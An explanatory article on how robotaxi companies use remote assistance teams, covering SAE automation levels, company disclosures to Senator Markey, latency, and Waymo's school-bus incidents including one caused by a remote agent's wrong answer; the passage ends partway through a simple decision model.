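# Why driverless cars still need remote human teams, and what removing them would require

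## What "driverless" means and which jobs remote workers do

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Passengers book it through an app, and in a growing number of American cities it arrives with nobody behind the wheel. The automated driving system, made up of the car's sensors, computers and software, steers, brakes and watches the road. Each large US operator also employs a remote team to respond to requests from the cars, talk to passengers, deal with the police and, at some companies, move a stuck car remotely. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest US fleet, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), and staffs its remote operation around the clock.

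A "driverless" car has no one in the driver's seat, but it may still have a remote team working from an office. Several fleets have removed the safety monitor, an employee who rides in the car or follows in another to stop or correct it. Removing the remote team is a separate step, and no large operator has publicly done it.

### The levels of driving automation

Engineers usually describe automated driving with the six-level scale in *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the car industry. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) and sorts driving features by how they divide the work between the machine and a human.

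That work is called the dynamic driving task. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a technically equivalent edition, divides it into six parts: steering, controlling speed, detecting and recognizing what is around the car, responding to it, planning maneuvers, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Deciding where to go and when to leave is "strategic" and falls outside the task. The task includes "tactical" choices, such as whether to change lanes, and "operational" ones, the split-second corrections of wheel and brake. When remote workers help a car, they mostly help with the tactical part.

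The definitions also depend on three other terms. The operating domain is the roads, areas, speeds and weather for which the designers built the system. The fallback is the response when something important breaks, or when the car is about to leave that domain. It may end in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. That can mean parking on the shoulder, but J3016 also allows a stop in the lane.

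At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed within its operating domain, while a human driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task but can alert a person to take over, and that person has to respond. A Level 4 system does the whole driving task and the fallback within its operating domain, and the design assumes that nobody will need to intervene. A Level 5 system has no domain restriction and could drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled human could, though it might still pull over until a white-out snowstorm passes, as a sensible human would.

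Makers of robotaxis that carry passengers without a safety monitor classify them as Level 4. These cars are restricted to service areas and have other limits, and SAE International considers it wrong to call a car with such limits "fully automated".

The manufacturer assigns a car's level according to what it intended the system to do, and SAE International's view is that no set of tests could conclusively determine the level. A prototype intended for Level 4 stays Level 4 even while a test driver sits in it with hands near the wheel. Because the level doesn't show whether anybody is supervising the car today, two plainer terms are needed. In supervised driving, the system drives while a person watches and must step in at once if it errs. In unsupervised driving, nobody has the job of catching its errors in real time.

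### Why Level 4 leaves room for asking

A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state unaided, but it may get help finishing the trip. J3016 defines one form of help, remote assistance, as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car so that it can continue a trip. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, recognizes an empty bag, and tells the system to proceed. In another, the worker supplies a new path around unannounced road construction. In both cases, the automated driving system still performs the whole driving task.

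The thing to ask is what happens if the worker never answers. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies about their remote staff, and the clearest reply on this point came from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that a missing answer should not affect the truck's safety, because the truck would carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. A system that now and then needs a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3 under J3016. (SAE International adds that one shouldn't conclude from this that the system is unsafe.)

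A company can therefore call its cars "fully autonomous", in the loose sense of Level 4, and employ a remote team without contradicting itself. But "autonomous" is still a poor word for these cars. SAE International avoids it, partly because a system that depends on outside parties for important functions is better described as "cooperative".

In practice, cars also contact remote workers in more situations than the J3016 definition suggests. Under J3016, remote assistance is for situations the system cannot manage. Waymo's letter to Markey describes requests to the remote team for information or advice that cars send even when the system could confidently proceed without a reply. Some of these requests only concern whether the cabin is occupied or clean.

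### Sorting the jobs

It is hard to tell from their job titles what these people do. Waymo has Remote Assistance agents, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has TeleGuidance tacticians. Motional says in its letter that it does not use "Remote Assistance Operators", but it also describes its Remote Vehicle Assistance agents, who do much the same work.

It is more useful to ask whether the person is watching continuously, whether they can move the car, and who is responsible for avoiding a crash.

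| Job | Watching continuously? | Able to move the car? | Who has to avoid a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor | Yes, in the car or from one behind it | Can stop or correct it | The monitor, whenever the system errs |
| Remote monitoring | Yes, from elsewhere | Depends on the tools | The system, unless the watcher must step in at once |
| Remote assistance | No, waits for a request | Only through advice the system can refuse | The system |
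| Remote driving | Yes, for as long as it lasts | Yes, with direct control | The remote driver |
| Rider support | No | No | The system |
| Roadside recovery | No, travels to the car | Yes, at the wheel or with a tow truck | The worker, once moving the car |

The last column is about design: whose job it is to react in time. Legal liability is another matter.

One person may do several of these kinds of work in an afternoon. Tesla's remote staff speak to riders over an audio link, send guidance to cars and, in rare cases, drive them. Waymo's US-based Event Response Team handles collisions, talks to police and riders, and arranges towing. Motional sends field staff to cars it can't help remotely.

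Being on call is different from monitoring. SAE International illustrates this with a fire alarm, since a person can become aware of the alarm without having been monitoring it. A remote assistant waiting for a request is likewise on call, but a safety monitor has to keep watching because some of the errors the monitor is there to catch will not trigger an alarm.

Remote monitoring is the hardest row to define. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a set of slides from a European symposium on automated driving, describes it as continuous or occasional checks on a vehicle's state so that staff can spot problems and respond promptly. That would include someone scanning a screen for stalled trips. But BSI (2023), the British standards body's vocabulary, classifies some watchers differently, based on what they are there to do. Under its definition, anyone who monitors the road remotely,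 ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention, is doing remote driving, even if they haven't touched a control. BSI's entry for remote assistance excludes such interventions.

International rule-writers haven't settled the terms either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarizes a proposal whose submitter counted 19 references to remote functions in a draft UN text that defines only one such function, "remote termination". Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, is to explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were not meant to have different meanings.

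### Tesla, Waymo and Zoox at the edges

Three of the replies to Markey contain cases that strain the table. All of it is the companies' own description of their own tools.

Tesla's letter mostly describes ordinary remote assistance. Staff watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it. They can then advise the car, change its path or destination, reboot its systems, or "nudge" it a short way forward or back at low speed. As a "last resort", they may take direct control. They can do so only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the automated driving system grants access, and they can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gives a stricter condition, that direct input begins only from a standstill.

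That is remote driving on any of the definitions above. While it lasts, a person in Austin or Palo Alto directly controls the car and has to watch for pedestrians. This alone does not disprove Tesla's claim that the system drives itself. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that suffers a failure, makes itself safe by parking at the side of a campus road, and only then returns to its yard under a remote driver.

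Tesla's stated purpose does not quite fit that example. The company says it wants to be able to move a car that may be in a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a field worker. A car stuck across a traffic lane has stopped, but if other people need it moved quickly, stopping has not removed all of the risk. It would help to know how often this happens, especially now that Tesla has begun taking safety monitors out of its cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

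Waymo told Markey that it has no remote drivers. It also described a tool for the rare case when a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. With it, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 17, 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

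Here the human decides that the car will move and roughly where it will end up, but does not use a steering wheel or similar control. Whether that counts as driving depends on whether the automated driving system keeps checking for obstacles during the maneuver and can refuse to move. Waymo did not specify this in its description of the tool. If the system does both, the prompt is unusually blunt advice. If the person has to do the checking, it is remote driving at less than walking pace. Tesla's "nudge" raises the same question, and Tesla, too, lists it separately from direct control.

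Waymo reports that an outside certification company, TÜV SÜD, audited its remote assistance program in 2025 against AVSC (2023), an industry consortium's guide to best practice. The guide defines remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". In its letter, Waymo doesn't say whether the auditors looked at the 2 mph tool.

In its letter, Zoox wrote that its tacticians monitor the robotaxis in its fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Waymo, by contrast, denies that its agents continuously monitor any car or group of cars. Zoox's two claims are compatible as long as nothing urgent depends on what the tacticians notice. Zoox wrote that they do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision, and it described no way for them to intervene without a request. By that account, they do remote monitoring until a request arrives and remote assistance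 afterwards. If Zoox gave them a stop button and orders to use it, it would again have safety monitors, working from an office.

Loose wording makes these roles harder to follow. In its letter, Nuro mentions remote assistants who "supervise vehicles". In J3016, supervising is the human driver's job at Levels 1 and 2. Nuro presumably didn't mean that, since it also writes that the automated system is the only driver.

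### Is advice a share of the driving?

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the distinction between remote assistants and drivers lets companies avoid too much responsibility. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he summarizes and rejects the industry's position that a remote worker without a steering wheel isn't driving, so the computer is responsible for safety. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a Waymo is not really in autonomous mode when it "phones a friend". *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* argues that any advice from a human affects how the vehicle moves, so the person giving it is doing work that affects safety.

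The definitions support the critics more than the companies acknowledge. Maneuver planning is part of the driving task. EUCAD's slides classify remote assistance as a tactical function, and the UN proposal on "remote intervention" describes a system that needs support for tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire driving task. It is hard to see how both parts of that description can be literally true, because a person who draws a path around traffic cones has done some of the maneuver planning.

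SAE International treats the advice as an input to the system. Its definition of a remote driver excludes anyone who only creates conditions that the system senses or receives. For example, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign affects where the cars go but isn't driving them.

The companies gave Markey a similar account, and added that the car can refuse a suggestion. May Mobility's letter describes a system that has to validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Motional's cars will not proceed if there is an object in the planned path, whatever the agent suggests. Waymo says its system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Miller (2026) argues in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* that the arrangement is no stranger than a taxi driver radioing dispatch, and better than a car that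 freezes or guesses.

This answer works well for collisions, because the sensors can detect a cyclist who rides into the suggested path and the car can wait. It is much weaker when the worker was asked to identify an object. In the empty bag example, the system had classified the object as too large to drive over, so the worker's answer is useful only if it overrides that classification. To get past the bag, the car must accept advice that conflicts with its own perception, which means it can also accept a mistake. Markey's report cites what appears to be such a case, in which a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Federal crash investigators found the worker's error.

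The companies' hiring rules also seem inconsistent with the claim that the computer alone is responsible for safety. The companies check applicants' driving records and test for drugs. Tesla's letter lists "drowsy or fatigued driving" as grounds for taking a remote worker off duty immediately. Many employers drug-test people who never drive, but the driving-record checks are harder to explain if a remote worker's mistake can't affect safety on the road. The industry consortium has since issued separate guidance, AVSC (2026), on training and assessing remote assistants and on the human factors in their performance.

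*Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* argues that "driver" versus "non-driver" is the wrong question, which seems right. A remote assistant can have no part in braking for a child and still decide, for a few seconds, what the car will treat as true about the road ahead. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman objects that the companies' letters treat being in charge of the driving task as if it meant sole responsibility for safety. For Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, the harder problem is who is responsible when a remote assistant's mistake contributes substantially to a loss. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, found no legal clarity on that. Waymo says the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task, but Koopman points out that a car is not a legal person and can't be held responsible for anything.

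## How a car asks for advice and how the advice can go wrong

Suppose a Waymo reaches a construction site where traffic cones in an odd pattern close one lane, but it isn't obvious which. A request for advice there would be very ordinary. The example comes from *Fleet response*, Waymo's 2024 explainer on its remote assistance.

### One request from start to finish

When a car sends a question, such as which lane a set of cones closes, Waymo's software looks for an available agent certified to handle that type of request. Agents work from a common pool and aren't assigned to particular cars, so the person who gets the question has probably seen nothing of the trip. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an agent's account gives access only to the tools that agent is certified to use, and agents can't change their own permissions.

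The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the scene. The simplest advice is an answer to the car's question, such as "the left lane" when the car asks which lane is closed. This affects the car's path only indirectly, because the software still has to decide how to respond to the closure. An agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated scenes, draw a path for it to consider.

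The car then checks the suggestion against its current sensor data. In a video that Waymo cited to Markey, an agent suggests a route, and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes merging back onto the road, and the car merges. Sometimes the car stops despite the agent's input. It may then start driving again by itself, or a roadside worker may have to drive it away.

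Waymo says the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the time the agent spends looking and typing. The software keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and Waymo wrote that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves it before the agent answers. For example, traffic cones may look different from ten meters closer, or a truck that blocked the view may drive off.

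Waymo concludes that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its system. That seems fair, but when the car hasn't resolved a situation by itself, the human's reply can determine what it does next, so those replies matter more than their small share suggests. A more useful number would be how often a human answer changes the car's plan. Markey asked for that proportion, and Waymo withheld it as a trade secret. Futurism reported a less charitable explanation from Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, who says the industry is secretive because the numbers would make clear how far away truly autonomous vehicles are.

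Other companies divide the work differently. Motional's car typically stops or slows to a crawl and sends the agent its own plan with the request. The agent approves the plan or offers another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a jam at a pickup area. May Mobility's agents also approve choices the car proposes that may take it outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Zoox's tacticians can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see its planned actions, before they assess the scene or suggest a path. Nuro describes only "limited, structured input". Aurora's specialists give its trucks context about events such as an unusual road closure, and Interiano compares this to what a dispatcher does for a human truck driver.

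Approving a plan is presumably quicker than drawing one, but at May Mobility an approval can lift a limit that the software would otherwise follow. Waymo's explainer describes a similar case, in which an agent helps a car pull into a private driveway to make room for a truck on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars don't normally drive onto private driveways. Getting such an exception is often the reason for asking, and a human driver would use the driveway too. But when an answer sets a rule aside, the software can't use that rule to check the answer.

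The car's classification also depends on what it does while it waits. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote that he did not know what Waymo's system does during the wait, but that he would call it Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. Waymo has since told Markey that the car keeps making its own driving decisions until the answer comes.

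### Latency

Senator Edward J. Markey also asked how long information takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. His office collected the following one-way figures, which exclude the time a person needs to think.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case, where published |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippine centers | 250 ms | – |
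| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. Waymo's are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and it didn't tell Markey how much longer. Motional's messages take nearly four times as long to go from car to agent as from agent to car, presumably because the car sends video while the agent sends back only a short message.

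Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, since its American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that latency is two-thirds higher for the Philippines than for the American centers. Both have a point, because light in optical fiber covers roughly 200 km per millisecond. A distance of 1,000 miles therefore adds about 8 ms, while 12,000 km across the Pacific adds at least 60 ms, which would be more than half of the 100 ms gap between Philippine and American latency.

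Delays of this size are serious for remote driving. A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the command to brake takes another moment to arrive. In 300 ms, a car travels about 1.3 m at 10 mph and 8.7 m, about two car lengths, at 65 mph. It travels farther while the driver reacts. Steering is also harder, because the driver is correcting a position the car has already left and can easily overshoot. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla caps remote driving at 10 mph, which keeps these distances short, and its software checks the connection quality before accepting a command.

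Advice is much less sensitive to network delay. A car that has stopped to ask about cones loses nothing if the answer arrives a quarter of a second late. The whole interval between the agent's look at the scene and the car's next move matters more, and the human takes up most of it. If it lasts five seconds, a cyclist at 12 mph travels 27 m. Cutting 200 ms from the network delay would shorten the interval by 4 percent. The car has to keep watching the road to account for what changes during the rest.

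A collision in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026 shows this division of labor when a car has no time to ask for advice. A child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, in front of a Waymo traveling at 17 mph. At that speed a car covers 2.3 m in 300 ms, so no remote worker could have braked in time. The car braked on its own, slowing to under 6 mph before contact by Waymo's estimate, and the child had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that a remote agent in Novi, Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

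Milliseconds of latency are therefore probably the wrong thing for Markey's office to worry about in remote assistance. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for this kind of work. Zoox came closer to the right concern when it wrote to Markey that, even if a tactician's view is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality" or presents a safety risk. That assurance is weaker when the agent misreads something already in view.

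### The school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to attract attention for driving past school buses that had stopped for children. The company traced many of these incidents to its software, but in one later incident a remote agent gave the car the wrong answer. News coverage has tended to treat the two kinds of failure as one, although each needs its own fix.

The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo with no safety monitor came out of a side street on September 22 and met a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side,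 past the stop arm. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at pickup and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would comply. A district spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said it would not.

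In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA also asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus. It requested video of any remote involvement in the incidents and an explanation of how Waymo designs and changes the remote agents' interface.

A week later Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It had already installed new software on all of them by November 17, so no car had to go to a garage. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars' practice of stopping for school buses had come into conflict with their attempts not to block buses. A software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car yielding to a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the lights were still flashing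 or the stop arm was still out.

Waymo linked 12 citations to this behavior, all from September 25 to November 14, and reported no collisions. It said the sensors and software for detecting pedestrians and avoiding crashes were fully working while the cars drove past. The explanation doesn't involve remote workers. The software made the mistake, and the fix was to prioritize staying put for a school bus over getting out of its way.

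### A wrong answer in Austin

The incidents continued after the new software. On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

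The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe what happened next. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo. There was no crash.

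The preliminary findings don't explain the agent's answer. The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" doesn't show which part the agent meant to deny. The agent may have misread the picture or pressed the wrong button. Four human drivers had already gone past by then, which may have made it look as if nobody had to stop. These explanations are guesses until the NTSB finishes its investigation.

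Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or was looking at outdated information because of a slow connection, but neither explanation fits well. The agent was in Michigan, one of the two states where Waymo has American centers, and Waymo's workers without US licenses are in the Philippines. The bus was already showing its signals when the Waymo stopped and still had its arms out when the Waymo drove on, so a connection delay would have to have been many seconds long to matter.

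Waymo may already have known that its cars had trouble recognizing active signals. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, reported that the company met the Austin district in December to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". The recall concerned what a car did after it had begun to yield to a bus. Data on light patterns would help with the earlier step of deciding whether the lights are on, which is what the question sent on January 12 was about.

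Incidents continued, and the NTSB is also examining one from January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 cases and Atlanta's schools nine by the end of January. Another incident followed in Austin on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. It is also looking for the causes of those later incidents. Answers from remote staff may explain several of them or only the one.

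Waymo told CBS News in January that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that it is confident its cars do better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's buses. But Austin has vastly more human drivers than Waymos, so the totals mean little without the number of stopped buses each group met. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number its cars had met.

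Waymo's more recent defense is stronger. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, the company had received no citations since March. But those months include the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation. The NTSB may reach its own conclusions early in 2027, since CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months. The board can't compel Waymo to do anything, but companies usually adopt its recommendations.

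### What the onboard check can catch

Markey's office thinks the January incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It does for some kinds of danger, but not all. The cyclist in Waymo's video was safe from a careless suggestion because the car's sensors detected the bicycle regardless of the path the agent proposed.

The path past the bus was physically open, and other drivers had gone past. The car's only reason to stay was a traffic rule that applied only if the vehicle across the road was a school bus with active signals, which was what the car had asked about. Once the software accepted "No" as the answer, none of the rules it was applying prohibited driving on, and a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. Every safeguard Waymo listed in the recall report could have been working perfectly when the car drove on.

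Waymo wrote in its letter that its system "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", and that it validates the system's performance in every software release. That assurance is narrower than it may seem, because a "No" in answer to a car's question isn't a path suggestion. Waymo also made the broader claim that the car can reject any suggestion if it deems that appropriate. But a car that asks a question because it is unsure may have no reason to reject the answer.

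It can have a partial reason, though. Let *p* be the car's own estimate of the probability that the signals are on, and *e* the rate at which agents get such questions wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are on after an agent has answered "No" is:

*pe* / (*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*))

Suppose, for illustration, that agents are wrong 2 percent of the time. If the car was undecided (*p* = 0.5), the "No" lowers the probability that the signals were on to 2 percent. If the car was already 90 percent sure they were on, the probability only falls to about 16 percent. A one-in-six chance of illegally driving past children is far too great a risk to take to save a minute, so that car should stay where it is and ask again. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't include how sure the Austin car was.

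The formula also assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the car's. That is optimistic, because the agent understands the scene better than the software does but sees it only through the car's cameras. If low sun washes out a flashing light for the software, it may wash it out for the agent too.

An obvious improvement would be to require more evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes". A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait for no reason, but a wrong "No" may let it drive past a child who is about to cross. Waymo could let a single "Yes" keep the car in place but require a second agent to confirm a "No", or several seconds of video without a flashing light, before the car acts on it. The same could apply to other answers that release a car from a rule, such as those about whether a road is closed or a police officer is waving traffic through.

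Requiring a second opinion before every move would make cars wait longer, and a waiting car can be dangerous too. Around the beginning of March 2026, a confused Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The requirement would have to be limited to situations where a wrong move is clearly worse than waiting, such as when the car is near a school bus, but not when it is blocking an ambulance.

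### The people who answer

Where the onboard check is weak, safety depends more on whether the agent gets the answer right. The companies' letters to Markey and their staff's later statements to his office show fairly well who these agents are.

| Company | Where they work | Driver's license | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US, with five years of driving history | 12 hours |
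| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions for physical disability | – |
| Nuro | US | US | – |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | US, for at least three years | About 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities | US or Philippine, with five years' clean record | Typically 9 hours |
| Zoox | Several US centers | Required | – |

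Unlike the other companies, Waymo has about half of its agents in the Philippines. These agents need a valid Philippine driver's license, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars drive. They don't handle collisions or other complex emergencies.

Markey's office considers a foreign license no substitute for an American one, because the rules of the road differ. The concern is reasonable, since a driving test in another country might not cover, for example, the American rules about school buses. However, the agent who answered "No" was in Michigan, and one case isn't enough to tell whether agents in the US or abroad make more mistakes. Waymo scores its agents on correctness, so it could presumably compare the two groups, but it did not give Markey the results.

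Training varies widely between companies. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes classroom work, a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility's agents start in simulation, then assist live vehicles away from public roads, and finally help cars in traffic under supervision. Waymo tests its agents separately on each type of request before they handle live ones, and recertifies all of them every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must complete remedial training to get it back. Tesla takes agents off active duty for coaching if an audit of their cases finds a gap in their knowledge.

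Shift length also varies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora trains its staff to manage fatigue and lets them report it without penalty. Perhaps its trucks request help rarely enough to make a 12-hour shift tolerable, but outsiders can't judge that because Aurora hasn't disclosed how often they do.

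Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is around them and what is about to happen. A driver who has been on East Oltorf Street for a minute gains it with little effort, having seen the bus slow down, its lights come on and its arms swing out. A remote agent joins partway through, with a question on the screen. Rewinding the video can show the agent some of what happened earlier, but it takes time, and Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness. Motional also tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Companies have good reasons to want quick answers, since a stopped car holds up traffic, but agents who know they are being timed may be less inclined to rewind.

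The 300 ms finding concerns people who steer, so it doesn't apply to agents who answer questions, who could do badly even on a perfect connection. A more relevant experiment would show agents recorded encounters in which the right answer is known, and vary how long they have to answer, whether they can rewind and how the question is worded. Some agents might be asked "Is this a school bus with active signals?" and others asked separately whether it is a school bus and whether its signals are active, with a "can't tell" option for each question. Waymo already trains its agents on playback of real events, so it has most of what it would need to run this experiment.

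An agent's mistake can also affect later trips. Motional uses paths its agents have reviewed, combined with data from the car, as "high-confidence training data" so that its software requests help less often. If an agent approves a bad path and nobody notices, the software may learn to take that path without requesting help.

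## Why cars ask, and the errors they make without asking

According to Senator Markey's office, remote assistants step in when a car's system "either cannot proceed or is unsure how to proceed". These cases range from a strange object in the road to a passenger who has fallen asleep, and better driving software would eliminate some of them much sooner than others.

### What cars ask about

Cars often ask for help because they can't identify something, as with the empty bag that looked too large to drive over and the Austin question about a school bus's signals. Water across a road is harder still, because cameras show its surface but not its depth. More training data and better sensors should steadily reduce these requests.

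Sometimes a car identifies everything around it correctly but still can't predict what people will do, because no sensor measures their plans. For example, a delivery van may be stopped in the only lane with its hazard lights on, and its driver may return in ten seconds or take much longer to carry a sofa upstairs. A remote worker who rewinds the video and sees the sofa can guess better than the software how long the van will stay, but could still be wrong.

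A car may also need to break an ordinary rule. If a fallen branch blocks the lane, the only way past may be across a solid line. A human driver checks for oncoming traffic and crosses it. Designers could let the software do the same, but they may want a person to confirm that the branch is real, since a car that crosses solid lines too readily will eventually do so when nothing is in the way. Police officers also sometimes need drivers to follow their instructions instead of the normal rules, as Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the car has to recognize the officer, work out that the gesture is meant for it, and follow the gesture instead of the light.

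Other requests have nothing to do with driving, so even perfect driving software wouldn't eliminate them. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car is stuck until someone shuts the door. A passenger who is asleep at the destination has to be woken, and one who can't be woken may need an ambulance. An operator could install motorized doors, but somebody would still have to decide whether an unresponsive passenger is tired, drunk or ill.

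So the fact that a company employs remote workers doesn't show that its cars drive badly.

### Rare events and growing fleets

Engineers call an unusual situation an "edge case" and the full set of them the "long tail". Each is rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds and that a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average. It would then meet an edge case of some kind about every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would run into about one a year and improvise. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would run into about 200 a week, but its engineers would see any particular kind only about once a year.

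A fleet that drives twice as many miles meets twice as many edge cases, even if each car drives as well as before. Waymo's fleet has been growing quickly. Its school-bus recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, and its latest recalls cover 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Expansion also exposes the fleet to new kinds of events. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said at the time that "the edge cases are different" on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Pierre Kreitmann, a director of software engineering at Waymo, warned that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can also be different there,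 and the problems over the following year involved both construction and police activity.

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that Waymo's expansion is exposing edge cases faster than the software can handle them. It also objects that freeway construction is too common to count as an edge case. Both claims can be true, because a particular arrangement of cones, signs, trucks and impatient drivers may still be new to the software.

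### When asking is worth the wait

A small, illustrative model shows how a remote team changes a car's decisions. Its numbers are invented, and no company has said that its cars work this way.

Let *p* be the chance that the car's reading of the scene is wrong, *C* the harm from acting on a wrong reading, *W* the harm from waiting for an answer, and *S* the harm from stopping with nobody to ask. One unit of harm might be a short delay for the passenger and the cars behind.

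If the car proceeds, the expected harm is *pC*. If it asks a remote worker who is always right, the cost is just *W*. A car with a team should therefore proceed without asking when:

*pC* < *W*

Without a team, the alternative to proceeding is to stop until the scene changes or somebody comes to fetch the car. The car should then proceed when:

*pC* < *S*

Suppose *C* = 100,000, *W* = 1 and *S* = 50. With a team, the car should proceed only if the chance of error is below 1 in 100,000. Without one, the limit rises to 1 in 2,000. The sensors and software are the same, but the limit is fifty times higher because stopping is so much worse without a team.

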